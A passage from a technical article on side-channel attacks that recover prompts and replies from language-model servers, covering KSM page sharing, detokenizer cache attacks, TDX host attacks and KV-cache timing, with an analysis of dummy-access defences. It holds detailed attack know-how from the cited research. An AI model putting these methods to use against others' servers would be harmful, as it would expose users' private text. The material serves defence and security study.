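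The Linux kernel leaves KSM off by default, but software installed on top of it may turn it on. Proxmox's *Kernel Samepage Merging (KSM)* states that Proxmox VE enables KSM by default. The page advises hosting companies to consider disabling it because of side channels, and mentions that the law in some countries may require this. OpenDev's *Kernel Samepage Merging (KSM)*, an installation script for development versions of the OpenStack cloud platform, also turns KSM on, because its users tend to run short of memory before processor time. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6.7 had it off by default.

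Amazon's Firecracker, a hypervisor for small virtual machines that runs the Lambda service, has the strictest policy. In June 2026 bacarrdy (2026), in *vmm*, proposed an option that would let operators register guests' memory with KSM. Although the option would have been off by default and documented with a warning about side channels, the developers declined it. One of them explained that Firecracker serves hosts with many untrusted tenants, and that the option would contradict the project's guide for production hosts, which recommends disabling KSM.

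The host's settings still matter with Firecracker. Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023) found that it adds no protection of its own against attacks on the processor's shared parts and relies entirely on the host and guest kernels. bacarrdy's proposal includes a test that operators of any Linux host can use. In `smaps`, the kernel's detailed listing of a process's memory, the flag `mg` marks regions that a program has registered for merging. If the memory of the model server, or of the guest that contains it, has no such flag, KSM will not merge its pages even when ksmd is running.

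### What private weights cost

Gao and colleagues found that private loading in llama.cpp increased loading latency by 17%, and that it increased memory use by nearly 32% when they ran two or more instances of a model for several users. They describe the harm to performance as significant.

The slower loading should matter little for most servers, because they load a model only once, when they start. If loading takes 30 seconds with memory mapping, a 17% increase would add about five seconds. After that, the program reads the weights from main memory with either loading method, so there is no obvious reason for it to generate text more slowly. The delay matters more for services that start a new model process for every job. Private loading also makes it harder for the operating system to free memory when it runs short. The system can drop pages that come from a file and read them again later,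 but it has to write private pages to swap space before it can reuse their memory.

The extra memory needed without page sharing depends on how many tenants run their own copy of the model. Suppose three tenants each load an 8.5 GB model, about the size of the Llama 3.1 file that Adiletta and Sunar used in their test on English text. Suppose also that each instance needs another 2 GB of its own for conversations and temporary results, and that everything is held in main memory.

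| Arrangement | Weights | Private working memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three instances map one file | 8.5 GB | 6 GB | 14.5 GB |
| Three instances have private weights | 25.5 GB | 6 GB | 31.5 GB |
| One server holds the weights and answers all three tenants | 8.5 GB | about 6 GB | about 14.5 GB |

Private weights add 17 GB here, an increase of 117%. The general formula shows why Gao and colleagues' figure is so much lower. Let *W* be the size of the weights, *P* the private memory that each instance needs anyway, and *n* the number of instances. With shared weights the total is *W* + *nP*, and with private weights it is *n*(*W* + *P*). The relative increase is therefore

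(*n* − 1)*W* / (*W* + *nP*)

With two instances, memory use doubles only if *P* is zero. The more private memory each instance needs, the smaller the percentage increase. An increase of 32% with two instances means that *P* is about 1.06 times *W*. With three instances, *P* would have to be 1.75 times *W*, or almost 15 GB per tenant in the example.

Such large working memories would be unusual for short conversations with a model that runs entirely on the CPU. More likely, most of the weights were on the graphics card, which would make *W*, the part in main memory, much smaller. Gao and colleagues' machine had such a card, but they don't name the model or give the exact number of instances when discussing the figure, so this is a guess. Either way, the 32% is a poor basis for planning another server. An operator can instead measure *W* and *P* and put them into the formula.

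In the design in the last row of the table, one process holds the weights and the tenants send it requests, so no tenant needs access to the file. This avoids the overhead but introduces a different side channel. Such a server often reuses the work it has done on the beginning of an earlier prompt, and a faster reply can then reveal that another user sent the same beginning. The reuse involves the server's store of intermediate results, not memory pages, so an operator who moves tenants to a common server also needs to address this leak. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao (2026) propose delaying such replies until they would have been ready without the reuse.

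### What KSM saves and what it uses up

Switching KSM off increases memory use only where KSM was saving memory. According to the kernel's documentation, the saving is the memory that merging has freed, minus 64 bytes of bookkeeping for each page that KSM tracks on a 64-bit processor. If the three tenants in the example ran in separate virtual machines and KSM merged all their weights, it would free 17 GB. Tracking the three copies' 6.2 million pages would take about 0.4 GB, leaving a net saving of 16.6 GB.

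Where few pages match, KSM can use more memory than it saves. A page is 4,096 bytes, or 64 times the size of one bookkeeping entry, so a program that registers more than 64 pages for each one that merges saves nothing. According to the documentation, scanning can also use a lot of processor time, and some installations disable KSM for this reason alone. An optional controller that adjusts the pace of scanning lets ksmd use up to 70% of a processor by default.

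In *NUMA-Aware Kernel SamePage Merging (KSM)*, Red Hat generally advises that disabling KSM gives better performance "unless you are oversubscribing the system memory", which means promising the virtual machines more memory in total than the host has. This is almost the reverse of Adiletta and Sunar's warning that disabling deduplication reduces performance. VMware warns that ending sharing on an oversubscribed host may leave too little free memory and force the hypervisor to swap, which can slow everything down noticeably. The company advises administrators to watch free memory and swapping, and to add memory or move machines elsewhere if necessary.

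The performance loss from switching off KSM depends mainly on whether the host has enough memory. A provider that reserves the full memory of every virtual machine can switch it off and may even gain speed. If the provider has sold more memory than it owns, it would have to buy more or accept fewer tenants. Large models make this more expensive because their weights are a large block of identical data that KSM could otherwise share.

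Li measured how much memory containers save by sharing identical files across images. The test used pairs of slightly different versions of six common server programs. When the containers read all the files in their images, sharing reduced memory use by 16% to 49%. In normal operation, the reduction ranged from 4% for the database Redis to 47% for the web server Tomcat. For the machine-learning library TensorFlow, sharing reduced memory use in operation from 1,028 MB to 934 MB.

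Refusing this kind of sharing would thus have used less than 100 MB more memory for the pair of TensorFlow containers, which is little compared with an 8.5 GB model. An operator could reasonably keep only the model's files separate and let tenants share ordinary libraries, but shared code can leak too. In Yarom and Falkner's attack on GnuPG, the pages that revealed the key contained program code.

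### When the weights are in GPU memory

If the model runs on a separate graphics card, most of the weights don't need to stay in main memory once the program has copied them to the card. The embedding table remains exposed because most local programs still do the embedding lookup on the CPU. All the settings described above therefore still matter, but they protect much less data.

Private copies therefore need less extra memory. In the 8.5 GB file, each number takes up slightly more than one byte, so an embedding table for 128,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each takes up about 0.56 GB. If this table is the only model data left in main memory, private copies for three tenants take up about 1.7 GB, which is 1.1 GB more than a shared copy. When the whole model runs on the CPU, private copies need 17 GB more.

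A similar saving should be possible without a graphics card. A program could copy only the embedding table into private memory and leave the other weights in the shared file, since a dense model reads those in the same order for every token. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Adiletta and Sunar tested this. The method would not be safe for a mixture-of-experts model, because the token determines which sub-networks' weights the model reads.

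Page-sharing settings do not affect the card's own memory. KSM merges pages of main memory. Three processes that each load the model onto the card normally need three copies on the card, or 25.5 GB, whether or not they map a common file. Operators who have accepted that memory use have little reason to object to using another gigabyte of main memory.

If the program also does the embedding lookup on the GPU, the CPU reads the model file only while loading it. Tenants can then map the same file without revealing tokens through it, so loading private copies would not help against these attacks. Hugging Face's Transformers works this way only when it runs the model on the GPU, so an operator has to check where the lookup happens before deciding that a shared model file is harmless.

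## What still leaks when no model data is shared

Private copies of the weights stop Flush+Reload on the embedding table. But the server still converts every prompt into tokens and every reply back into text, and these lookups go through caches shared with other programs. Researchers have recovered text from these lookups without access to any shared page of the model. The most important attack for ordinary servers, from September 2026, targets the detokenizer.

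### Recovering replies from the detokenizer

Weiss and colleagues reconstruct a model's replies with an ordinary program that runs on the same machine as the server and has no special privileges. The detokenizer's table lies in the server's private memory, which rules out Flush+Reload, so the program uses Prime+Probe on the L1 data cache. If the table starts at the beginning of a page and the cache has 64 sets, a lookup uses this set:

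set = ((token number × size of an entry) mod 4,096) ÷ 64, rounded down

With 32-byte entries, for example, tokens 1,000 and 1,001 both use set 52, because two entries fit in one cache line. Every 128th token after either of them also uses that set. Many tokens therefore share each set, and other activity on the core disturbs the measurement. Weiss and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the token from a single measurement of all 64 sets, and it was right less than 1% of the time.

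An attacker can remove some of this noise by measuring the L1 cache only around the moment the server converts a token. The table is private, but the detokenizer's code comes from a library file that other programs can also map, so the attacker can use Flush+Reload on the code to detect when a conversion is about to happen. In a test with 1.2 million conversions, this method detected 97.66% of them with no false alarms.

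A language model then resolves most of the remaining ambiguity. The researchers sort the measurements into 64 groups, replace each measurement with a symbol for its group, and fine-tune a model to translate the series of symbols into text, 32 tokens at a time. Each symbol carries at most 6 bits of information, while identifying one token out of 128,000 takes about 17. But the preceding words often leave only a few dozen plausible candidates, and 5 bits are enough to distinguish 32. The translation still depends on the cache measurements, since the model's success rate fell almost to zero when the researchers gave it the same symbol for every token.

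For the attack to work, the attacker's program must run on the same physical core as the server, which requires simultaneous multithreading to be on. The server process must run for a long time, because the table's layout in memory can change with every restart. The attacker also needs access to the library's code, and must be able to send prompts to the server and see the replies to learn which measurements go with which tokens.

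Personal computers often meet all these conditions. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, accepts prompts from any process on the machine by default. A shared server can meet them too. Having one server hold the weights and answer every tenant saves the most memory, but it also gives each tenant the access that this learning phase needs.

On a laptop running Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, the learning phase took about six minutes with 250 specially designed prompts and gave a success rate above 55%. With ordinary conversation, the attacker needed about 7,650 prompts and three hours to reach 53%. An operator who looks only for strange prompts could therefore miss the attack.

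### How much of a reply comes back

Weiss and colleagues tested replies from three public collections on a laptop and a desktop, with 8th- and 11th-generation Intel processors. They used both llama.cpp and Hugging Face's library, and each range in the table covers the four combinations of machine and library.

| Replies | Model | Success, first 32 tokens | Success, whole reply | First 32 tokens exactly right |
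|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat (general conversation) | Phi-3-mini | 55.2–61.6% | 84.0–87.4% | 13.1–18.4% |
| UltraChat | Llama 3 | 25.5–44.5% | 56.7–74.8% | 2.6–7.8% |
| ChatDoctor (medical advice) | Phi-3-mini | 63.9–84.7% | 90.1–92.9% | 0.3–36.1% |
| ChatDoctor | Llama 3 | 34.2–51.9% | 59.8–81.2% | 2.7–6.0% |
| Code-Alpaca (programming) | Phi-3-mini | 84.9–90.2% | 88.4–95.9% | not given |
| Code-Alpaca | Llama 3 | 50.1–81.6% | 49.4–86.9% | not given |

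Llama 3 is harder to attack than Phi-3-mini because its vocabulary is four times as large, so more tokens share each cache set. Medical and programming replies are easier to attack than general conversation, probably because their wording is more predictable.

The success rates overstate how much an attacker would learn. Another language model judged the reconstructions. Weiss and colleagues write that it checked whether two texts meant the same thing, or whether two programs did the same thing, but the instructions they print are much looser. For general conversation, the judge was to accept a reconstruction that captured "the same topic, intent, structure, style, or key points", even if it was incomplete. One reconstruction counted as a success even though it replaced a sentence about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome with one about cyanobacteria and fungi. In the two text collections,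 at most 1% of whole replies came back word for word.

The character-level scores allow a rough comparison with attacks on shared pages. The paper labels them as distances, for which lower would be better, but they rise and fall with the other measures of quality, so they are almost certainly similarities. If so, whole UltraChat replies averaged between 63% and 83%, while Gao and colleagues reached 94.8% for replies by watching a shared embedding table. The prompts and models differ, but ending page sharing seems to make the attacker's recovered text noticeably worse. Names and numbers are recovered least accurately, since a language model cannot guess them from context.

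Most of these results also come from favourable conditions. The researchers measured the conversion of each token 50 times in advance and then matched the measurements to existing replies, instead of taking measurements while a model generated text. Their one live test used OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can manage a user's files and services, with Phi-3-mini running on the same machine. The attack succeeded on 30.12% of first segments, compared with 61.55% in the corresponding prepared test. Weiss and colleagues attribute the drop to irregular timing and to measurements that did not line up properly with the tokens.

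The attack was also weaker on a newer processor. On a 13th-generation Intel Core i9, the success rate for first segments of UltraChat replies was 38.4% with Phi-3-mini, compared with about 58% to 62% on older processors running the same software. With Llama 3, it was 32.0%, compared with about 40% to 45%. The researchers suspect that newer prefetchers add misleading cache accesses. Intel's hybrid consumer processors, which began with the 12th generation, also offer multithreading on only some cores, and the attack works only while the server is running on one of these.

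The live result is the most useful for choosing a defence. Even with a lenient judge, a 30% success rate is too high for a server that handles medical or legal text. But Weiss and colleagues tested only Intel processors. They also ran the attacker and the server under one operating system, so their results are weak evidence of the risk to tenants in separate virtual machines.

### Private code, shuffled tables and restarts

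Ending the sharing of model data does not affect the detokenizer's table, because the table was never shared. Switching KSM off, loading the weights privately or giving each tenant a separate model file does not change the table's lookups in the L1 cache.

An operator could stop sharing library code by giving the server its own copy of the tokenizer library and preventing other accounts from reading it. The copy would take only megabytes of extra memory, whereas private weights can take gigabytes. Without the shared code, the attacker would lose the signal that a conversion is about to happen. Weiss and colleagues did not test their attack without this signal, but they needed it to separate the lookup from everything else the core was doing, so losing it would probably weaken the attack considerably. The lookup would still leave a trace, so private code is a useful extra obstacle but not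 a reliable defence.

Weiss and colleagues propose rearranging the table while the server is running, so that what the attacker has learned no longer applies. They point out that the attacker can then start learning again. This took six minutes on the laptop, which gives a rough idea of how often the server would have to rearrange the table. Doing so once an hour would leave it exposed for most of each hour.

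Randomizing the table once, at startup, is not enough. Hugging Face's library already does this, yet with Phi-3-mini the attack on UltraChat replies worked about as well against it as against llama.cpp. To be useful, shuffling must also change entries' positions within their pages, because that position determines the cache set. At 32 bytes per entry, Llama 3's table would be only about 4 MB, so frequent shuffling should add little overhead, but the researchers neither built nor measured it.

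They also propose restarting the server process regularly. This also changes the layout, but the server has to load the model again each time, and the attacker can study each new process. Restarts protect best when each process serves a single tenant and ends before anyone else can send it prompts. Restarting on a fixed schedule protects much less when many tenants use the server at once.

Access control addresses the same weakness, although Weiss and colleagues do not discuss it. If a local server required a password, a malicious program without it could not learn the layout by sending prompts. This does not help against tenants of a shared server, who have legitimate access.

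The L1 attack fails if the attacker cannot run on the server's core, for instance because the operator has disabled multithreading. Weiss and colleagues tried the last-level cache instead, which would have allowed an attack from another core, but found it impractical. The table's entries are spread over too many cache sets to check in the short time a conversion takes.

### When the host itself is the attacker

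All these measures assume that the machine's operator wants to protect the user. *TDXRay*, a paper by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, instead studies an attacker who controls the host. The victim runs a language model on that host in a confidential virtual machine protected by Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). Intel explicitly excludes side channels of this kind from the threats that TDX is meant to stop.

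TDX lets the host temporarily block parts of the guest's memory, which it needs to do for legitimate tasks such as moving the guest to another machine. When the guest next touches a blocked page, the host receives a report that identifies the page. To learn which of the page's 64 cache lines the guest used, the host tries to read them. The hardware returns only zeros, but each read takes measurably longer if the guest has recently used that line. Disabling multithreading does not prevent this, because the host can interrupt the guest and check the cache on the same core.

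Hornetz and colleagues used this to follow llama.cpp's tokenizer. The tokenizer looks up token numbers in a hash map, which divides the vocabulary into thousands of short lists. In their example, it looks up "Hello" by computing the list's number, 2,813, then going past the entry for "PAINT" to the one for "Hello". A host that sees which entries the tokenizer accesses and where it stops can usually tell which piece of text it was looking up.

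The attacker needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights, and companies that adapt a public model usually keep its public vocabulary. Running the model on a GPU does not prevent the attack, because the tokenizer still runs on the CPU. The attacking host must first send its own prompts to find where each vocabulary entry lies in the guest's memory. For Llama 3.2, whose 128,256 entries occupy 2,175 pages, this took about six hours with a method that the researchers call unoptimized. The results remain valid until the server process restarts, so a server restarted daily would still be exposed for about 18 hours out of 24.

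Once the host knew the layout, it needed to observe each prompt only once. The researchers tested 500 single-sentence questions and used a language model to pick the prompt out of the recovered fragments:

| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average character-level similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Prompts recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Prompts with less than 50% similarity | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |

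A second test used 500 invented personal profiles as prompts. The researchers searched the raw output without using a language model and found the complete credit card details in 79.2% of cases with Llama 3.2 and 93.6% with Gemma 3. For US Social Security numbers, the figures were 90.8% and 99.8%.

This attack observes the pieces of a card number almost directly, whereas the detokenizer attack has to guess from context, which works poorly for such numbers. This attack is therefore far more dangerous for the kind of data that people use confidential virtual machines to protect. However, the test conditions were easier than on a busy server. The guest had one virtual processor and ran a program written for the experiment, and the questions were short. A server that tokenizes several prompts at once would presumably be harder to follow.

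Changing the deduplication setting does not stop this observer, who needs no shared page. The host also could not merge the guest's pages with a neighbour's, because it cannot read the guest's pages to compare them. Even if the setting had an effect, a customer who distrusts the operator could not depend on it, because the operator controls it.

Protection therefore has to come from the software inside the guest or from the hardware. Hornetz and colleagues tested a lookup that reads memory in the same pattern for every token, and they regard a secret, random hash function as only a partial remedy. They also suggest three defenses they did not test. Intel could let guests stop the host from blocking their pages, the cache could isolate the guest's lines from the host's attempts to read them, and a program inside the guest could watch for an unusual number of page faults. In November 2025 they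 notified Intel and six companies that rely on confidential computing for private AI services, including Apple, Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Servers that skip part of the model

Some servers also leak through the model's layers, because they skip weights to save time. The layers contain thousands of units called neurons, many of which output zero for any given token. PowerInfer, a program for running models, can skip the weights it would only multiply by zero. *SparSEEty* demonstrates an attack on PowerInfer inside an Intel TDX virtual machine, again with a malicious host. Each neuron's weights take up 6 or 8 KiB, more than a page, so the host can tell from page accesses alone which neurons were active. The researchers assume the service has already stopped the embedding table from leaking.

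Fifteen neurons, each either active or inactive, can form 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns, in theory enough to distinguish a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. In practice, some tokens produce the same pattern, so the attacker tries the most likely next words first and keeps the first one that matches the observed pattern. With 100 neurons from the first layer, less than 0.03% of the total, the researchers recovered both prompts and replies almost completely. For all five models they tested, the recovered text scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that reaches 1 for identical texts. The monitoring slowed the server by 3.7% to 7.2%. The host needed a copy of the base model's weights but did not have to send the server any prompts.

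The attack affects only servers that skip weights. Two of the five models, Llama 2 and Gemma, rarely produce zeros, so the researchers had to modify PowerInfer to treat small values as zero. Someone who runs Llama 2 or Gemma in the ordinary way is not exposed. The simplest defence is to turn off skipping, which can reduce speed by as much as half.

Putting the most active half of the neurons on a GPU is less dependable. It defeated the attack on OPT-6.7B, where the score fell to 0.03, but the attack still scored perfectly on three other models.

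Mixture-of-experts models skip most of their weights by design, so operators cannot simply turn the skipping off. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, sends each token through 6 of 64 sub-networks, called experts, in each of 26 layers. There are about 75 million ways to choose 6 experts out of 64, so the choices across all layers come close to identifying the token.

*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates several ways to observe a model's choice of experts, and ending page sharing would stop only some of them. An attacker on the same core as the model can measure how heavily the model uses the L1 and L2 caches and infer how long each expert works, which shows roughly how many of the prompt's tokens each expert received. This measurement uses no shared model pages. In 99.8% of cases, it revealed which of 116 illnesses a health record mentioned.

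But those records followed a fixed template, so little else in the prompt varied. With free-form descriptions, accuracy was only 56.5% for short prompts and 68.8% for long ones, even though the researchers took the expert choices directly from the model. Random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time, so this is still a serious leak of the topic, though it reveals much less than the full text of the prompt.

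Ding and colleagues needed shared pages to reconstruct replies on a CPU. Their program asked the operating system to remove one page of each expert from memory and later timed how long the page took to read again. They recovered 92.8% of the reply's tokens. The paper describes the requirement as a shared software library, but all the experts run the same code, so the pages that distinguish them must hold their weights. Not sharing the weights should therefore stop this variant. Other users of the same model also interfere with the attack. The share of experts that the researchers identified correctly fell from 99.2% to 81.4% when three other copies were running.

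The leak persisted when the experts ran on a GPU. Ding and colleagues again identified the illness in 99.8% of templated records, using the GPU's performance counters. They also recovered 82.5% of a reply's tokens through the cache that the GPU uses to translate memory addresses, although this too required the attacker to share the model's memory. They recommend restricting access to performance counters and to the system call that removes pages, and suggest running the experts in random order, but they did not measure how well any of these defenses works.

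### Tenants of public clouds

Large cloud providers already prevent several of these attacks between tenants. They disable deduplication across tenants and generally do not let two tenants use the same core at the same time, according to *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). This leaves a hostile tenant with Prime+Probe on the last-level cache, which Amazon had dismissed as impractical in a document on its cloud's security.

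Zhao and colleagues showed that cache attacks without shared memory are practical against some targets. They ran both the attacker and the victim as containers on Google's Cloud Run service, alongside other customers' traffic. The victim used a vulnerable implementation of ECDSA, a digital signature method. Once both containers were on the same machine, the attack took 19 seconds on average and recovered a median of 81% of the bits of a secret number used in signing.

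A language model is a harder target than the signature code. That code used particular cache sets in a regular rhythm, so the researchers could find them among the 57,344 sets of a typical processor in that cloud. A detokenizer reads a different entry for nearly every token, and the entries are spread over much of the cache. This obstacle made Weiss and colleagues give up on the last-level cache, even on an ordinary computer without other tenants. None of these studies recovered a language model's text from a neighbouring cloud customer.

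That is weak evidence of long-term safety, because judgements about what is practical can change quickly. With earlier methods, an attacker on Cloud Run would have needed at least 14.6 hours just to prepare to observe the whole cache. Zhao and colleagues reduced this to 2.4 minutes. For now, though, a customer of a large cloud has more reason to worry about other programs inside the same virtual machine than about another customer's programs.

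### Reuse of earlier prompts

Tenants who send prompts to a common server also face a leak through reused work, because a faster reply reveals that another user has sent a prompt with the same beginning. The server stores the reusable results in a key-value cache, which is separate from the processor's caches. Page deduplication settings do not affect this leak, because the serving software shares the results. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the time difference grows with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and fades under heavy load. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows that delaying only the faster reply does not solve the problem, because the requests waiting behind it still finish early. On an otherwise idle server, reusing 1,024 tokens brought 16 waiting requests forward by 68 to 69 milliseconds. Operators can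 close the leak between accounts by giving each account a separate salt, which prevents one account from reusing another's results. vLLM supports this, but the server then has to process identical text again for each account, and people who share an account can still detect one another's prompts.

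## How random dummy accesses hide a lookup, and how much they hide

Dummy accesses are reads of embedding table rows that the model does not need, made around each real read. They are most attractive where ending page sharing doesn't help, especially against a host that can follow a confidential virtual machine's reads one cache line at a time.

Adiletta and Sunar propose random dummy accesses without saying how to choose the rows or when to read them, and no published study covers these choices for an embedding table. The figures below that have no named source are therefore new calculations for Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and nobody has tested them on a running server.

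### The defence step by step

For each token, the server would do the following:

1. Choose *k* dummy tokens with a random number generator whose output the observer cannot predict.
2. Put the real token and the dummies in random order.
3. Read all *k* + 1 rows in one burst, including every cache line of each row.
4. Keep the real row and discard the rest, without any branch or memory address that depends on the real row's place in the order.

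For the last step, the program can multiply the real row by 1 and every other row by 0 and add up the results. If it instead fetched the real row from a list by its position, that fetch would reveal which row was real.

The designer has to decide how much of each dummy row to read, when to read it, how many dummies to use and how to choose them. Gao and colleagues point out that an attacker can watch any of a row's 128 cache lines. If dummy reads touched only the first line, the attacker could watch the second, which only real lookups would touch. A dummy read must therefore cover the whole row. It must also go through the caches in the normal way, because a read that leaves no trace in them can't hide a real lookup.

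Dummy reads should occur in the same burst as the real read. If they ran on a separate schedule, an attacker could still use the steady rhythm of generation to help filter out false hits. When Gao and colleagues withheld the timing from the language model that repaired the replies, character-level similarity fell by 12.7 percentage points.

### How an observer weighs the candidates

Some browser extensions try to protect web searches the same way, by sending invented queries along with each real one. Houssiau, Liénart and colleagues (2023), in *Web Privacy*, analysed an observer who sees a block of *N* queries, knows how the extension works and knows the user's habits. The observer's best strategy is to pick the query most likely to be real, given the whole block. Whatever the extension's design, this succeeds at least once in *N* times on average. A design reaches that minimum only if all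 the queries in a block are equally likely to be real.

The same reasoning works for embedding rows. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the next token is *x*, judging by the text so far, and let *q*(*x*) be the probability that a dummy is *x*. If *x* is the real token, all the other observed rows are dummies. The probability of this is proportional to *p*(*x*) times the product of *q* for the other rows, which equals *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) times the product of *q* for all the rows. That last product is the same for every candidate, so it cancels out:

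probability that *x* is real = [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] ÷ [sum of *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*) over all observed rows *y*]

With uniform dummies, *q* is the same for every token, so the observer looks for the word that best fits the context. If the dummies come from the model's next-token distribution, *q* equals *p*, every ratio is 1, and each of the *k* + 1 reads is equally likely to be the real one.

Suppose the model writes "The scan showed a small tumour", each word is one token, and the server adds nine dummies per word. For the last word, dummies drawn uniformly from the vocabulary might include "Ottawa", "semicolon" and a fragment of a Polish verb, so only "tumour" fits the sentence. Dummies drawn from the model's own distribution might include "cyst", "nodule" and "lesion", which fit just as well.

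The table gives the average probability that an observer who knows the preceding words would assign to the real word. The word probabilities in the second column are invented for the example.

| Word | Probability from context | 9 uniform dummies | 1,000 uniform dummies | 9 dummies from the model's distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 20% | 99.97% | 97% | 28% |
| scan | 0.2% | 97% | 20% | 10% |
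| showed | 20% | 99.97% | 97% | 28% |
| a | 30% | 99.98% | 98% | 37% |
| small | 5% | 99.9% | 87% | 15% |
| tumour | 2% | 99.7% | 72% | 12% |
| Whole sentence | 1 in 42 million | 96% | 12% | 0.005% |

Nine uniform dummies give almost no protection because their combined probability of being the next word averages about 0.007%. Even "scan", at 0.2%, is almost thirty times as likely as all nine combined. The figures for uniform dummies are also minimums, because most of that 0.007% comes from the rare occasions when a dummy is a common word, and a typical set is even less plausible.

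A thousand uniformly random dummy accesses hide surprising words fairly well but hardly hide predictable ones. This is useful because names and unusual details are often the most sensitive parts of a text. But how surprising a word is depends on what the observer knows, so the dummies hide a patient's name less well from someone who already suspects that the patient is using the service.

The values in the last column exceed 10% because a dummy can be the same word as the real token. If the real token is "a" and the model gives it a probability of 30%, about three of the nine dummies will also be "a". Forcing all ten rows to be different doesn't make each one equally likely to be the real one, because it shifts the odds between common and rare words. Houssiau and colleagues correct for this in their condition for perfect protection.

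### Dummies that resemble the text

Drawing dummies from the model's own distribution takes almost no extra computation while the model is generating a reply, because it has just computed that distribution to choose the real token. The server must use the distribution it actually samples from. If it always picks the most likely token as the real one, an observer who has a copy of the model and knows the text so far can work out that token despite the dummies.

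Prompts are harder to protect, because the server looks up all their tokens before the model has made any predictions. The server could draw dummies according to how common words are in general. It could also use predictions from a smaller model, but that model's embedding table would need protection too.

The 0.005% in the table is also too optimistic for a whole sentence, because it assumes an observer who guesses each word as it arrives and ignores later bursts. Suppose the second burst contains "scan", "court", "recipe" and seven other words. The server draws the next nine dummies from words that could follow "The scan", so the third burst might contain "showed", "revealed", "confirmed" and "detected". Together, these make "scan" more likely and "recipe" less likely. The likelihood of a candidate history is the product of the probabilities of all ten rows given that history, so each burst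 supplies ten pieces of evidence about the words before it. Only the last word of the reply keeps the full protection shown in the table, because no burst follows it.

Houssiau and colleagues warn of the same weakness in web search, where successive queries are related, and suggest disguising a whole search task at a time. For a language model, this would mean preparing *k* complete decoy replies and reading one row from each in every burst. Even if an observer sorted the rows into ten coherent texts, they would have only a one-in-ten chance of picking the real one.

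Generating nine decoy replies with the same model would multiply the computing by ten. Replaying stored text would take much less. *X-Search* (2018) does this for web search, mixing each real query with randomly chosen queries that users sent earlier. A model server could not safely replay its customers' old replies, because the observer can read the decoys too. It would need harmless text that resembles its real traffic, and a large stock of it, because anyone who recognises a decoy from an earlier conversation can rule it out.

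Even perfectly plausible dummies can reveal the subject. "Tumour", "cyst" and "lesion" hide the diagnosis but show that the conversation is medical. Dummies from unrelated fields hide the subject, but then anyone who learns the subject some other way can pick out the real word. Houssiau and colleagues proved that this trade-off is unavoidable. Let *a* be the observer's best chance of finding the topic, and *b* the best chance of finding the exact query once the topic is known. If all *N* queries in a block are equally plausible, then

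*a* × *b* ≥ 1/*N*

With ten queries per block, reducing *a* to 10% raises *b* to 100%. If the designer balances the two, neither can fall below 32%. In a simulation with blocks of ten, the researchers' own method fell short of even this limit at most settings. The choice is easy for a medical chatbot. Everyone already knows the topic, so the dummies should be other medical words.

Experience with private web search suggests that roughly plausible dummies are not enough. TrackMeNot, a browser extension, periodically sends fake queries, and GooPIR combines each real query with several fakes. According to *CYCLOSA* (2018), both took their fakes from news feeds and dictionaries, and attackers could easily tell them from real queries. In *OB-PWS* (2012), Balsa, Troncoso and Diaz examined six such systems and found vulnerabilities in their designs. Houssiau and colleagues add that a successful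 attack also exposes everything an observer has already recorded. The same would be true of recorded cache traces, and better language models would improve the observer's estimates of *p*.

### Observers who see only part of the table

An attacker who watches 200 rows doesn't notice most uniform dummies. The average number of false hits per token is

*k* × 200 ÷ 128,256

which gives 0.016 for 10 dummies and 1.6 for 1,000. In the English test by Adiletta and Sunar, the attack recovered up to 40% of the tokens, or 0.4 real hits per token. With 10 dummies, such an attacker would get one false hit for every 26 real ones and could ignore the defence. With 1,000, there would be about four false hits for every real one. The two would be equal at about 260 dummies.

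Choosing dummies by how common they are in English works much better against this attacker, who watches common words. If 40% of such dummies are on the watched list, 10 of them produce four false hits per token. That is more than twice as many as 1,000 uniform dummies produce, with about a hundredth as many memory reads.

But dummies drawn by English word frequency would hide an API key poorly. A key's short hexadecimal strings are rare in English, so their *q* is tiny and the ratio *p*/*q* is very large. A server that handles both kinds of text could draw half its dummies by word frequency and half uniformly. Each token's *q* is then at least half of what either method alone would give, so its ratio is at most twice what it would be under the better method for that token.

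The detokenizer needs far fewer dummies if the attacker can distinguish only the 64 sets of the L1 cache. After 100 random dummy reads, the chance that a given set remains untouched is (63/64)¹⁰⁰, or 21%, and after 300 it is below 1%. A more careful design would read one entry from each of the 63 sets that the real lookup does not use. Every lookup would then touch each set once and read only 64 cache lines, or 4 KiB. This design would not protect against an attacker who can distinguish individual lines.

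### When the same text comes back

Fresh random dummies lose most of their value when the observer sees the same token twice and knows that it is the same. The real row appears both times, while each dummy has only a small chance of coming up again. With 1,000 uniform dummies, the number of false candidates left after *m* observations is, on average,

1,000 × (1,000 ÷ 128,256)^(*m* − 1)

After the second observation, about 8 are left, and after the third, about 0.06. Text often repeats on a real server. A user may paste the same key several times in a session, and many services put the same instructions before every conversation.

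Dummy accesses hide prompts better than replies, because the observer sees all of a prompt's tokens together. A 100-token prompt with 1,000 dummies per token would touch about 54% of the table. An observer would need about 20 repetitions of the prompt to eliminate all the false candidates by comparing the sets of entries touched each time.

Research on AES led to a similar result. Blömer and Krummel (2007), in *Analysis of Countermeasures Against Access Driven Cache Attacks on AES*, calculated how many candidates for a byte of the key an attacker can rule out, on average, after watching one encryption:

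((*m* − 1)/*m*)^(*rw*) × *m* × *v*

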